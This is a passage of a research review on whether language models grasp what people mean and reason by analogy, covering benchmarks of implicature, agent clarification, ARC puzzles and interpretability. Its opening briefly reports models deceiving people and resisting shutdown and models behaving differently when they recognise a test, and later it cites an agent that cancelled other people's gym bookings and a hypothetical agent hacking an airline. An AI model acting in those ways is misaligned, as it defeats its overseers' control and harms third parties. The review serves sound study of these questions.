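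The most telling evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be a machine that understood its instructions and went against them to pursue a lasting goal alien to humans. Carlsmith said in 2025 that he had not yet seen a clear case. Models had deceived people and resisted being shut down, but mostly to finish a task, to serve goals that people could understand, or perhaps out of a drive to survive. These cases are worrying, and they count against the view that a model that understands its instructions will always follow them, but they do not particularly support the idea that models have alien drives.

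Machines that stay obedient as they become more capable and independent would support Barnett's side. In 2024 he asked Yudkowsky whether a model would contradict Yudkowsky's theory if it could work towards goals over several months about as well as a very able person, follow instructions as people meant them, and still let people change it or switch it off. Soares had proposed a different test of moral understanding, which was to train a model only on text up to and including 1990 and then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. If the model worked out why it is so hard to name the right values directly, and suggested a way round the problem, Soares would take that as some evidence that it could think deeply about the subject. He added that this would not make the model's own values safe to follow.

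Carlsmith proposes testing generalisation by training a system to choose acceptable actions from one range of options, then offering it quite different kinds of options and counting how often it chooses badly. Researchers would have to keep some of the hardest cases out of training, since a system that has practised on every test may have learned only the tests. They could then measure how much the filter errs and check whether its errors are harmless oddities or attempts to gain power.

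The experiments would be less informative about a machine that recognised them as experiments and changed its behaviour in response. They also cannot include the most important situation, in which an AI destroys the world. Engineers can mark a rude answer as wrong and retrain the model, but as Bensinger points out, nobody would be alive to do that after such a disaster.

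## 2022–2026: How well language models work out what people mean

Barnett and his critics argued about whether GPT-4's understanding of people made machines safer, but few of them questioned the third of the four claims in the reassuring argument, that a system with broad concepts works out what people mean. Researchers have since tested this claim on conversations and on agents built from language models, which can act through tools such as a file manager or a booking system.

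Suppose Nadia tells such an agent to free up space on her disk. She wants room to keep working without losing anything she would miss, so the agent should delete temporary files, even though erasing everything would free the most space and best satisfy the literal request. If that does not free enough, and the only other large item is a folder of old videos, the agent should ask her, because nothing on the disk shows whether she still wants them.

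A question is worth asking when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of the question. Say that a question costs Nadia half a minute. The other figures are also invented:

| Item | Chance she wants it kept | Cost of losing it | Expected cost of deleting it | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 1% | 5 minutes | 0.05 minutes | Delete |
| Only copy of old videos | 20% | 10,000 minutes | 2,000 minutes | Ask |

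An agent needs several abilities to handle requests like this. If Nadia had said only that her laptop wouldn't save a file, the agent would have had to infer what she wanted it to do. It has to fill in limits she did not state, such as not deleting the only copy of something. It also has to notice when she is mistaken, for example if she says the videos are all on her backup drive and they aren't, and to know when to ask her a question.

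### What a speaker implies

If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the implied answer is no. Linguists call this kind of implied meaning an *implicature*. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on 600 such exchanges. The researchers wrote two versions of each, one ending "which means yes" and the other "which means no", and checked which one a model gave a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86%. Models trained only to predict text scored around 60%, but most models trained on a wide variety of instructions did much better. GPT-4, which the researchers added later, scored 82%, and matched people when prompted to reason step by step. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 94% on dialogue from a Chinese sitcom,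 while people scored 93.1%.

The gap has reappeared on harder tests. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 examples in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*. Some examples depend on the word "some", which usually implies "not all". Others come from newspaper articles, invented dialogues and real telephone conversations. One caller says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that the family plays golf near home. The model has to judge whether the implied statement is true.

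*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question fixed and changes the situation. "Don't you feel cold?" may be a sincere question, but when a timid guest says it to a host sitting by an open window, it means "Please close the window." The model chooses among five interpretations, each of which would fit the question in some other situation.

| Material | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
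| Newspaper articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Invented dialogues | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| One question in different situations | 88% | 67% (o3) |

The lower rows probably exaggerate the difference. The telephone conversations provide only 50 examples, and the human score averages several people's ratings of each one, which cancels out many individual mistakes. Arai and Ren kept an example only if at least four out of five people agreed on the answer, which almost guarantees a high human score. They then picked 400 difficult ones from these examples, partly by looking for disagreement between people and models. Both tests also predate the newest models.

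Some of the mistakes come from reading too much into a remark, rather than taking it too literally. In one of Arai and Ren's examples, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with groceries and asks "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

### What a right answer shows

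A model can also get an answer right for the wrong reason. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversations, including the sentences meant to imply the answers, and asked the models only whether each implied statement was true. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every "some" example right. They may have relied on "not all" usually being true. The test also counts every implied statement as true, so a model that always answered "true" would get full marks.

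Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Living near a golf course does not prove that anyone plays golf, so a model that answers "false" may have taken the question to be about strict proof.

Pairs of examples give better evidence when a small change alters the right answer. Suppose a friend says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that you could help. The friend then adds that Cai must have done it by now. A model that follows the conversation should become less confident that Cai needs you, while a model that had only learned to prefer non-literal answers would fail this second step. On the telephone conversations, the best model got both steps right in 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people.

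Even this shows only how a model answers test questions about a conversation. A model might understand a request in a test but not apply that understanding while deleting files, so researchers have also given agents tasks to carry out.

### Limits that nobody states

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 scenarios around a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can share a podcast, with one earbud each. An agent that only connects the AirPods has done what the user said. But stereo can send different sound to each ear, and the balance is set far to the right, so the agent should also switch to mono and centre the balance. Another request, "Delete old documents to free up space", is similar to Nadia's, and the agent should spare active projects and files that have no backup.

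GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. On average, it met 72.7% of the requirements in each scenario, which means many of its failures were partial. In scenarios about irreversible actions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 50%.

These figures don't measure how often agents get ordinary requests wrong, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised draft scenarios to make models fail and discarded any that all the leading models passed. They did not test people, and the agents could not ask questions. In 156 partly successful runs, the researchers found that agents often acted without checking a calendar or an existing setting that would have shown what the user needed. For example, an agent may know what mono sound is for but not check whether it is on.

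### Requests that rest on a mistake

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. The researchers wrote 16 tasks like this and ran each with the user's claim true and with it false, and they also ran versions with no claim. The table shows how often 27 agents went ahead. All 27 predate the newest generation, and all acted reliably when the claim was true.

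| | Record is empty | Record shows one item |
|---|---|---|
| User says it is empty | 95% | 28% |
| User makes no claim | 83% | 67% |

So the user's mistake made the agents safer, because they could check the claim "It is empty" and could probably also infer from it why the user thought it was fine to delete the folder. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, the newest models in the study, never acted on a false claim.

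The earlier agents did worse when the mistake concerned a record they had not opened. For example, a user asks to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva, and the search displays one reservation but gives a total of two. In tasks like this, 36 earlier agents acted on the visible record in 54% of runs. When the search displayed both records, the rate fell to 20%. Most of the agents could report the total correctly when asked, but most of those still went ahead in at least a quarter of their runs.

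The newest models always opened the second record and then never acted without checking which record the user meant. When only one record matched, they acted in at least 96% of runs, so they were not just refusing to act. This is some of the best evidence that more capable systems read intent better, though Zhao and colleagues did not measure how people would do.

### When to ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions. More than half were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked the questions directly, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about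 5% of the time.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied requests where a wrong guess can do more harm than mistaking one Annie for another, such as requests to delete an old version of some code or restart a service. They based 69 tasks on documented incidents and the behaviour of real tools, and worded each request in 32 ways. The wordings differed only in how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do.

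Among the runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were correct and within bounds when the request named its target exactly, but only 8.6% were when it used a vague phrase such as "the old one". The agents could see several things that fitted the phrase, and usually picked one instead of asking.

The models also acted almost as often when a mistake could do a lot of damage (64.0% of runs) as when it would do little (65.5%). By the rule for Nadia's disk, greater potential damage should have made them much more likely to ask. However, the models were fairly small, and Ji and colleagues had turned off the usual requests for confirmation.

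How often an agent asks questions also depends on the software around the model, known as the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, another harness. A low rate therefore does not always mean that the model failed to notice a gap in the instructions.

People are not an ideal standard for handling ambiguity either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a task together rarely asked about an ambiguous reference. They acted on a guess and sorted out any confusion later, which is sensible when mistakes are easy to undo. Language models sometimes asked straight away.

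Telling a model to ask more does not solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to get the missing information. They trained a small model to do better by scoring each question on how much the user's reply helped:

value of a question = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without it)

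Suppose the model starts with a 20% chance of naming the right actress. If asking "Which film do you mean?" gets a reply that raises this to 80%, the question scores ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. "Could you tell me more?" might raise it only to 25%, which scores 0.22. A separate reward taught the model to ask when a query was ambiguous and to answer when it was clear. The trained model beat the strongest rival method on three tests, although the rival used a larger model.

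### Does anyone measure intent?

In July 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argued in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, an essay first published by the magazine IEEE Spectrum, that no major benchmark measures whether AI does what people mean. They borrow an old joke from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores in which someone asks if there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. No request can rule out every such answer, so people rely on one another to make reasonable guesses about what they mean.

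Their proposed "Genie coefficient" (a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality) would measure how far an agent's behavior departs from what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. It covers two kinds of fault. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, misreads the request, for example by buying a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. A "golem" genie gets the right result but disregards everyone else's interests, for example by hacking an airline to book a seat. They warn that the measure must also count whether the agent does the job, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by constantly asking its user questions.

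Only the Dionysus fault is clearly a failure to read intent. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026), a follow-up for Lawfare, mentions an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. That agent understood which class the user wanted to attend.

*The Genie Problem* (2026), published in the software developer's newsletter EHO Musings a month after the essay it answers, objects that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. This is largely right, because Ruis and colleagues began in 2022, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had tested unstated limits on agents five months before Schneier and Raghavan's essay. Schneier and Raghavan can defend their claim only by relying on the word "major". They do mention related tests, and their complaint that nothing ties these together is fair. For example, Zhao and colleagues score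 an agent on whether it checks before acting, while Sirdeshmukh and Wetter never let it ask.

The newsletter also objects that nobody should rely on a model to understand what is reasonable. It recommends giving agents less authority and testing whether they ask for approval before consequential steps. This would limit the damage from a misreading, but an agent would still have to distinguish the steps its user would think consequential from harmless ones, which the newsletter concedes is the difficult part.

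### Missing context or missing common sense?

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or preparing a sales report, and blurred or removed information about the goal, the context or the constraints. They tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. With full instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. With the constraints removed, they finished 77.5% of the tasks, but no run counted as a success because every agent that finished had broken a rule.

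The scheduling task shows how this happened. The full instructions forbid the agent from opening certain protected files, and the tool descriptions warn that these files contain private information. The version without constraints leaves out the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Huang and colleagues still counted opening the files as a violation, though a conscientious human assistant would probably have opened them too.

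An error comes from *missing context* if a sensible person with the same information would have made it, and from *missing common sense* if that person would have avoided it. The scheduling agents lacked context, whereas Russell's climate controller lacks common sense, because anyone asked to reduce carbon dioxide would know without being told that people should survive.

Zhao and colleagues prove that some errors of missing context are beyond the reach of any intelligence. Suppose a search for Sophia Silva returns only the first matching reservation, and nothing else the agent can look up depends on whether there is a second. What the agent does can depend only on what it sees, so

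P(it cancels before asking, if there is one reservation) = P(it cancels before asking, if there are two)

When a search shows one matching reservation and gives no sign of another, a more capable agent has no more information than a less capable one. It can ask the customer every time, but that would also bother customers who have only one reservation. In tests where the search showed one match but there were two, the newest models acted in 93–100% of runs. When the search added a note that others might match, they acted in 3–14% of runs.

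An agent does need common sense, however, to notice that context is missing, even when it cannot supply that context. However intelligent it is, an agent cannot tell from Nadia's disk whether she still wants her videos, but a sensible one knows that people often care about their videos and that nobody can replace the only copy. Ji and colleagues' agents failed to show this common sense. They could not have known which object "the old one" meant, but they could see that there were several candidates. Greater intelligence should help agents avoid errors like these, and errors like the one with the AirPods, where the agent only had to look at a setting.

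When errors come purely from missing context, the remedy is to change something outside the model. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the user to a simulated shop, and the shop's search returned that customer first. Earlier agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then changed the search to withhold every account until the user gave a matching street address. As long as users knew their street and gave it truthfully, the wrong changes stopped, and the earlier agents completed as many tasks as they had before the second customer was added.

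## 2023–2026: Tests of analogical reasoning in language models

Language models often interpret what people mean correctly, but this does not show how they do it. Mitchell thinks that broad concepts rest on human-like analogy, and in 2021 she did not expect models to learn abstraction from more text. By the end of 2022, three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had reported that GPT-3 could solve many analogy problems at least as well as their students.

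### GPT-3 against the students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in a journal in 2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 and UCLA undergraduates four kinds of problem, without training the model on any of them.

They invented one kind, the digit matrices, for the study, so neither GPT-3 nor the students could have practised it. The matrices follow the rules of Raven's Progressive Matrices, the intelligence test with grids of shapes, but use digits. Here are two small ones:

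| First row | Second row | Third row | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2] [3] [4] | [3] [4] [5] | [4] [5] [ ] | 6 |
| [1] [3] [1 3] | [5] [6] [5 6] | [1 5] [6 3] [ ] | 1 5 6 3 |

In the second puzzle, the last cell of each row contains every digit from the other two.

GPT-3 scored above the student average on every type of matrix, although the best of the 40 students solved every problem. The model also tended to do worse on the same kinds of problems as the students. Both scored lower when the digits went up or down than when they repeated, and lower still when a problem combined several rules. Webb and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3 was doing something like human analogical mapping.

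The second kind used letter strings, like the puzzles Hofstadter and Mitchell had set for Copycat. Some were simple, but others reversed the string, doubled its letters or replaced them with words. For example, if "a b c" changes to "a b d", then "cold cool warm" should change to "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students. It also did well on verbal analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D". People did better than GPT-3 on the last kind, which involved choosing the story with the same pattern of causes as another.

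### An alphabet nobody has learned

The digit matrices were new, but letter-string puzzles had been in print since the 1980s, and many of them may have been in GPT-3's training data. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) offers a way to separate reasoning from memory by keeping the task but changing a familiar convention. In base 9, for instance, the number after 8 is written 10, so 7 + 5 = 13. Someone who understands addition can adjust to this, while someone who has only memorised sums will still answer 12. GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance on most of these "counterfactual tasks", but the paper concludes that they relied at least partly on methods that worked only under the usual conventions.

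Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, applied this idea to the letter strings. They gave the solver a "fictional alphabet" with some of the letters moved. In one, b and u are swapped, so the alphabet begins a u c d e, and b comes after t.

Suppose the solver has to change q r s t in the way the example changes. The rule is still "replace the last letter by the next one in the alphabet", but the answer is different:

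| | Ordinary alphabet | Fictional alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | a u c d → a u c e |
| Letter after t | u | b |
| Answer for q r s t | q r s u | q r s b |

Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and for some puzzles they replaced the letters with a made-up sequence of symbols. They recruited 136 people online and tested three OpenAI models. People did about equally well with every alphabet. The models got worse when letters moved and worse again with symbols. The averages over all the alphabets were:

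| Solver | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 75.3% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% |

When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came next in the new alphabet, it answered correctly at least 99% of the time, so the models' errors were not simply due to a failure to process the new letter order.

In the same study, about 39% of people's errors came from applying a different rule that also fits the example, such as changing i j k l to i j k e by the rule "replace the last letter with e". The figure was 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. The models more often applied a rule that did not fit the example.

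Even with the ordinary alphabet, the models generally did worse than these volunteers. This contradicts the UCLA result, and the main reason is that the volunteers scored higher than the students had. So whether a model is said to have reached "human level" can depend on which people the researchers recruit.

### Moving the blank

In a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell changed the digit matrices too. The original puzzles always had the blank in the bottom right corner. The new ones put the blank anywhere in the grid, or used symbols instead of digits.

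| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Using symbols made little difference, but moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 percentage points, even though GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine checks. GPT-4 may have scored higher when the blank came last because the answer was then also the next piece of text, which is what a language model is trained to predict.

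GPT-4 had a different weakness on the story problems, where its accuracy depended on the order of the answers. In one problem, a mule sees some pears, suspects that they are rotten and wants to find out, but cannot reach them and is disappointed. The task is to choose the matching story from two about Cindy, who cannot afford some records. In one, she suspects the records are bad, wants to buy them to check, and is disappointed. In the other, she wants the records, gets over her disappointment and then decides that they are probably boring. The first is correct because it has the same chain of causes as the mule's story. In the UCLA data, GPT-4 chose correctly in 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first, but in only 11 when it came second. When Lewis and Mitchell tested people, the order made no such difference.

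However, people's accuracy drops on some puzzles too. When letter puzzles combined three complications, such as doubled letters and a reversed string, people solved 26% and GPT-4 about 20%. Human accuracy also fell sharply on symbol puzzles with a single complication. The evidence that people are steadier than models comes mostly from the easier puzzles.

### Is it analogy or counting?

The UCLA group replied that scrambled alphabets test something besides analogy. A solver must count to find each letter's position, and language models of the time counted badly. The alphabet used in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint, which they borrowed from two earlier critics, begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a.

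Suppose that x y l k changes to x y l b. The last letter has moved two places along, from fourth in the alphabet to sixth. To change t n j r in the same way, the solver has to work out that r is twelfth and count on to the fourteenth letter, which is a. The answer is t n j a. With positions in place of letters, the puzzle is much easier:

- example: 1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 6
- answer: 9 10 11 12 → 9 10 11 14

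The published version, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025), reports that GPT-4 on its own solved 21.7% of these puzzles. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people. It wrote a short program to find the letters' positions and did the rest itself, though nobody had told it to use code or explained that positions mattered. When the researchers told this version not to run code, it solved only 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. When asked how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time.

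This is good evidence that counting caused most of the failures on this particular alphabet, but counting does not explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results. Many of their puzzles require no counting beyond finding the next letter, which GPT-4 could nearly always do in their alphabets. Filling a blank in the middle of a matrix or choosing between two stories about Cindy doesn't require counting through an alphabet.

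Webb and colleagues accept that the code turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, which GPT-4 had learned to solve in training. A critic might also raise this as an objection, but they think it helps their case, because the purpose of analogy is to understand something unfamiliar by mapping it onto something familiar. Mitchell had objected to Gentner's program partly because a person had to describe each situation in suitable terms before the program could match the situations, whereas GPT-4 found a suitable description here without help.

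Two years later the argument about counting mattered less. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models 1,200 puzzles each from the UCLA benchmark. The relevant letters were one place apart in the scrambled alphabet in half of the puzzles and two places apart in the other half.

| Model | One place apart | Two places apart |
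|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People (UCLA study) | – | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's best model, makes almost no mistakes on a test that GPT-4 mostly failed. This shows that language models can solve such puzzles, but it is weaker evidence that they have a general skill. All the puzzles use one alphabet from a published benchmark, which may have been in newer models' training data. Some models also do surprisingly worse on some types of puzzle than on others. When the letters were two places apart, Qwen solved 3% of the puzzles that involve correcting a wrong letter in a sequence, but about 75% of the others.

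### What happens inside the model

Test scores don't show whether a model maps relations or finds answers in some other way, so researchers have also examined the networks themselves. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied three fairly small open models using problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". To answer "George Orwell" by analogy, a model must extract the relation "author of" from the first pair and apply it to *1984*.

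The researchers dropped a problem if the model did not know who wrote each book, since it might fail from ignorance. They also dropped it if the model could answer without seeing Jane Austen's name, since it might just have associated *1984* with Orwell.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Lee and colleagues copied these numbers into another prompt that makes the model describe their content in words. They could often read the relation "author of" from the middle and upper layers when the model solved the analogy. The relation was usually missing from those layers when the model failed, although facts about the individual people and books were still there.

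They then tried to repair the failures. First they replaced the opening pair with one that had worked in another problem, which corrected 38.4% of the errors in the most responsive model, Gemma-7B. For the errors that remained, they copied the model's internal state at the second name (Jane Austen, in the example) to the word "as", which links the two pairs. This corrected another 38.1% of them. Together the two repairs fixed

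0.384 + (1 − 0.384) × 0.381 = 0.619, or about 62%.

In many cases in the second group, the model had apparently found the relation but not passed it on to where it was needed. People, by contrast, may struggle to see a relation but tend to find it fairly easy to apply once they have.

Lee and colleagues found something closer to Gentner's theory when they gave models pairs of stories. They looked for pairs of words, one from each story, whose internal representations were each other's closest match. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", although the words differ in meaning. When a model picked the right story, it had usually formed more of these matches with that story than with one that merely used similar nouns. When it picked the wrong one, this difference shrank or reversed. Nobody had programmed the models to align stories in this way. However, this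 correlation does not prove that the matches produced the answers.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) asked in *When Models Know More Than They Say* whether models hold information about analogies that they fail to use. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect analogies from the internal states of Llama 3 models, and compared the probes with the models' own answers. One task was to rank stories by how well they matched the moral of a given story. For example, a story about an entrepreneur who wept over early struggles but regretted nothing matches one about a village presenter whose setbacks made her stronger. The other task used phrases from Augustine's sermons, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded". A score of 1 means every true match ranks above every false one.

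| Method | Stories | Sermon phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Llama 3 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3's own answers | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| GPT-5.2's answers | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's answers | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The gap on the sermons may be weaker support for the paper's title than it seems. Parallel phrases usually stand next to each other in a sermon, and a program that considered only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, so the probe may have learned where the phrases were. This clue was missing when the researchers asked for the models' own answers, because they had shuffled the phrases. On the stories, the probe did no better than Llama's own answers.

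GPT-5.2 and Claude did far better on the stories, but outsiders cannot inspect their internal states. Researchers have looked for human-like mapping inside small models, so it is unclear whether the large models that scored well use it.

### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, is a set of puzzles that Mitchell has described as an analogy challenge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle the rule is to copy a small pattern so that its centre lies on a purple square. ARC-AGI-2 has the same form as the original set, ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles combine ideas in more complicated ways. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of interactive environments in which the solver must also find out what the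 goal is.

AI systems did poorly on these puzzles for years, but scores on the second version rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning system in that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The best contest entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%.

Results for OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with its standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it goes. The run cost $26,000. The same model scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a provider adapter.

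A correct grid also does not show that the solver used the concept the puzzle's designer intended. Suppose the purple square is in the bottom right-hand corner in every example. "Copy the pattern to the purple square" and "copy it to the corner" fit the examples equally well, just as "get the coin" and "go to the end" both fitted CoinRun's training levels. If the purple square is also in that corner in the test grid, either rule gives the correct answer. Researchers can find out which rule a solver used by moving the square or by asking for the rule as well as the answer.

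*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents 200 puzzles in the ARC format, each based on something from the real world, such as a cat, a set of rings on a pole or a pulley. In one, some cells stand for ice, some for cold water and some for hot water. Ice melts only where hot water touches it, and the cold water at the end fills as many cells as the ice and hot water did together. The puzzle has no label for ice, so the solver has to see the resemblance, which is what Mitchell means by analogy across distant domains.

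Eighty undergraduates had one attempt at each puzzle and described in a sentence what they thought it represented. For the models, a puzzle counts as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded.

| Solver | Exactly right | Allowing small slips |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 48.3% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2% | 43.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2% | 8.6% |

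Among the students, correct answers correlated moderately with correct analogies (0.39). Some saw the analogy but made a mistake in the grid, and others got the grid right without seeing the analogy. One puzzle represents Kepler's second law, that the line from a planet to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Chen and colleagues admit that the puzzle is a little far-fetched and can be solved just by noticing that the purple area never changes size. Only one of the six students who tried it succeeded.

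Like people, the models tended to solve puzzles when they recognised the right analogy. Gemini recognised the pulley in every pulley puzzle and solved 67% of them, while GPT 5.2 never recognised it and solved none. This was the most striking of many categories, so it does not show how strong the link is overall. But it suggests that models at least sometimes need the intended concept to find the rule, as people do.

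Chen and colleagues also built a system modelled on Copycat. It prompts language models to propose concepts, lets these "slip" to related ones, turns each into a program and revises the programs that fail. It solved 9 of 17 puzzles chosen to be hard for the models on their own. The models could therefore produce the concepts needed for those nine, at least when prompted to look further. But the system also combined two models and allowed repeated corrections, so slippage may not fully explain the result.

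People's lead over the models in *ARCANA* may not last, because the study included no models from the newest generation and scores on ARC-AGI-2 nearly quadrupled in a year.

### Mitchell in 2026

In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Mitchell returned to the podcast where, five years earlier, she had doubted that machines could carry their skills from one domain to another. Asked what had surprised her most, she said it was that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get AI to where it is now: "I never would've dreamed it." The interview shows that her position has only partly changed.

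Mitchell calls AI an "alien" kind of intelligence because it learns and reasons so differently from people, although it learned from human writing. She compares studying it to studying babies and animals, where psychologists cannot take a clever performance at face value. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst prevented the horse from seeing the questioner, it failed, because it had been reading people's faces. Mitchell's modern example is an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams but could also answer them without seeing the diagrams.

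She calls the underlying ability *competence* and what a system shows on a test *performance*. (This is a psychologist's use of "competence", narrower than the ability to predict and act that the word has meant so far.) A student who has memorised a textbook solution can perform well without competence, while one who understands the method may panic in the exam and perform badly. Both kinds of mismatch appear in the tests of analogy. GPT-3's score on ordinary letter strings overstated how far its skill extended, as the reordered alphabets showed. GPT-4's 21.7% on the scrambled alphabet understated its skill, because it could find the rule once it had a way to count.

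Mitchell now questions whether transfer is the right test. A program that had learned one Atari game failed when the paddle was shifted a few pixels, so it clearly could not transfer what it had learned. But language models have trained on nearly everything people have written, and in her words "they don't have to transfer anything". This is a fair concern. If nobody can find a problem that is new to the model, success does not prove that the model makes analogies, but Mitchell's theory also loses its most natural test.

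### A new connection in mathematics

The podcast's host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, put a harder case to her. Paul Erdős, also a mathematician, had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, a square of side one gives four pairs, and two equilateral triangles of side one joined along an edge give five, the most possible. For large numbers of points, the question is very difficult. An AI model had recently solved this *unit distance problem* by combining two parts of mathematics in a way that hardly anyone had tried. Strogatz said mathematicians would regard such a connection as an aesthetic high point if a person had made it.

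Mitchell agreed that it is creative to bring two unexpected things together and have the result work. Seeing that an idea from one field fits a problem in another is close to her own definition of analogy, which is perceiving two different things as the same at some abstract level. But she did not say that the model had perceived such a similarity. The result reminded her of EURISKO, an early program by Douglas Lenat that generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas. Most were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She does not know how many wrong paths the new model took, or how it identified the right one.

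The number of wrong paths a system tries helps show whether something guides its search or it is simply fast. Suppose, for illustration, that mathematics contains 1,000 general techniques and that one pair of them solves a certain problem. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so a system that tried them in random order would need about 250,000 attempts on average. Speed is enough to explain the success of a system that needs that many. If a system finds the right pair within fifty attempts, something is guiding it towards promising combinations, plausibly a sense of which problems resemble each other.

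A system that tries many combinations can still be using analogy. Copycat also proposes many possible matches, partly at random, and keeps the ones that fit together. This approach works unusually well in mathematics, because a system can check whether a proof is valid without anyone judging whether the idea was interesting.

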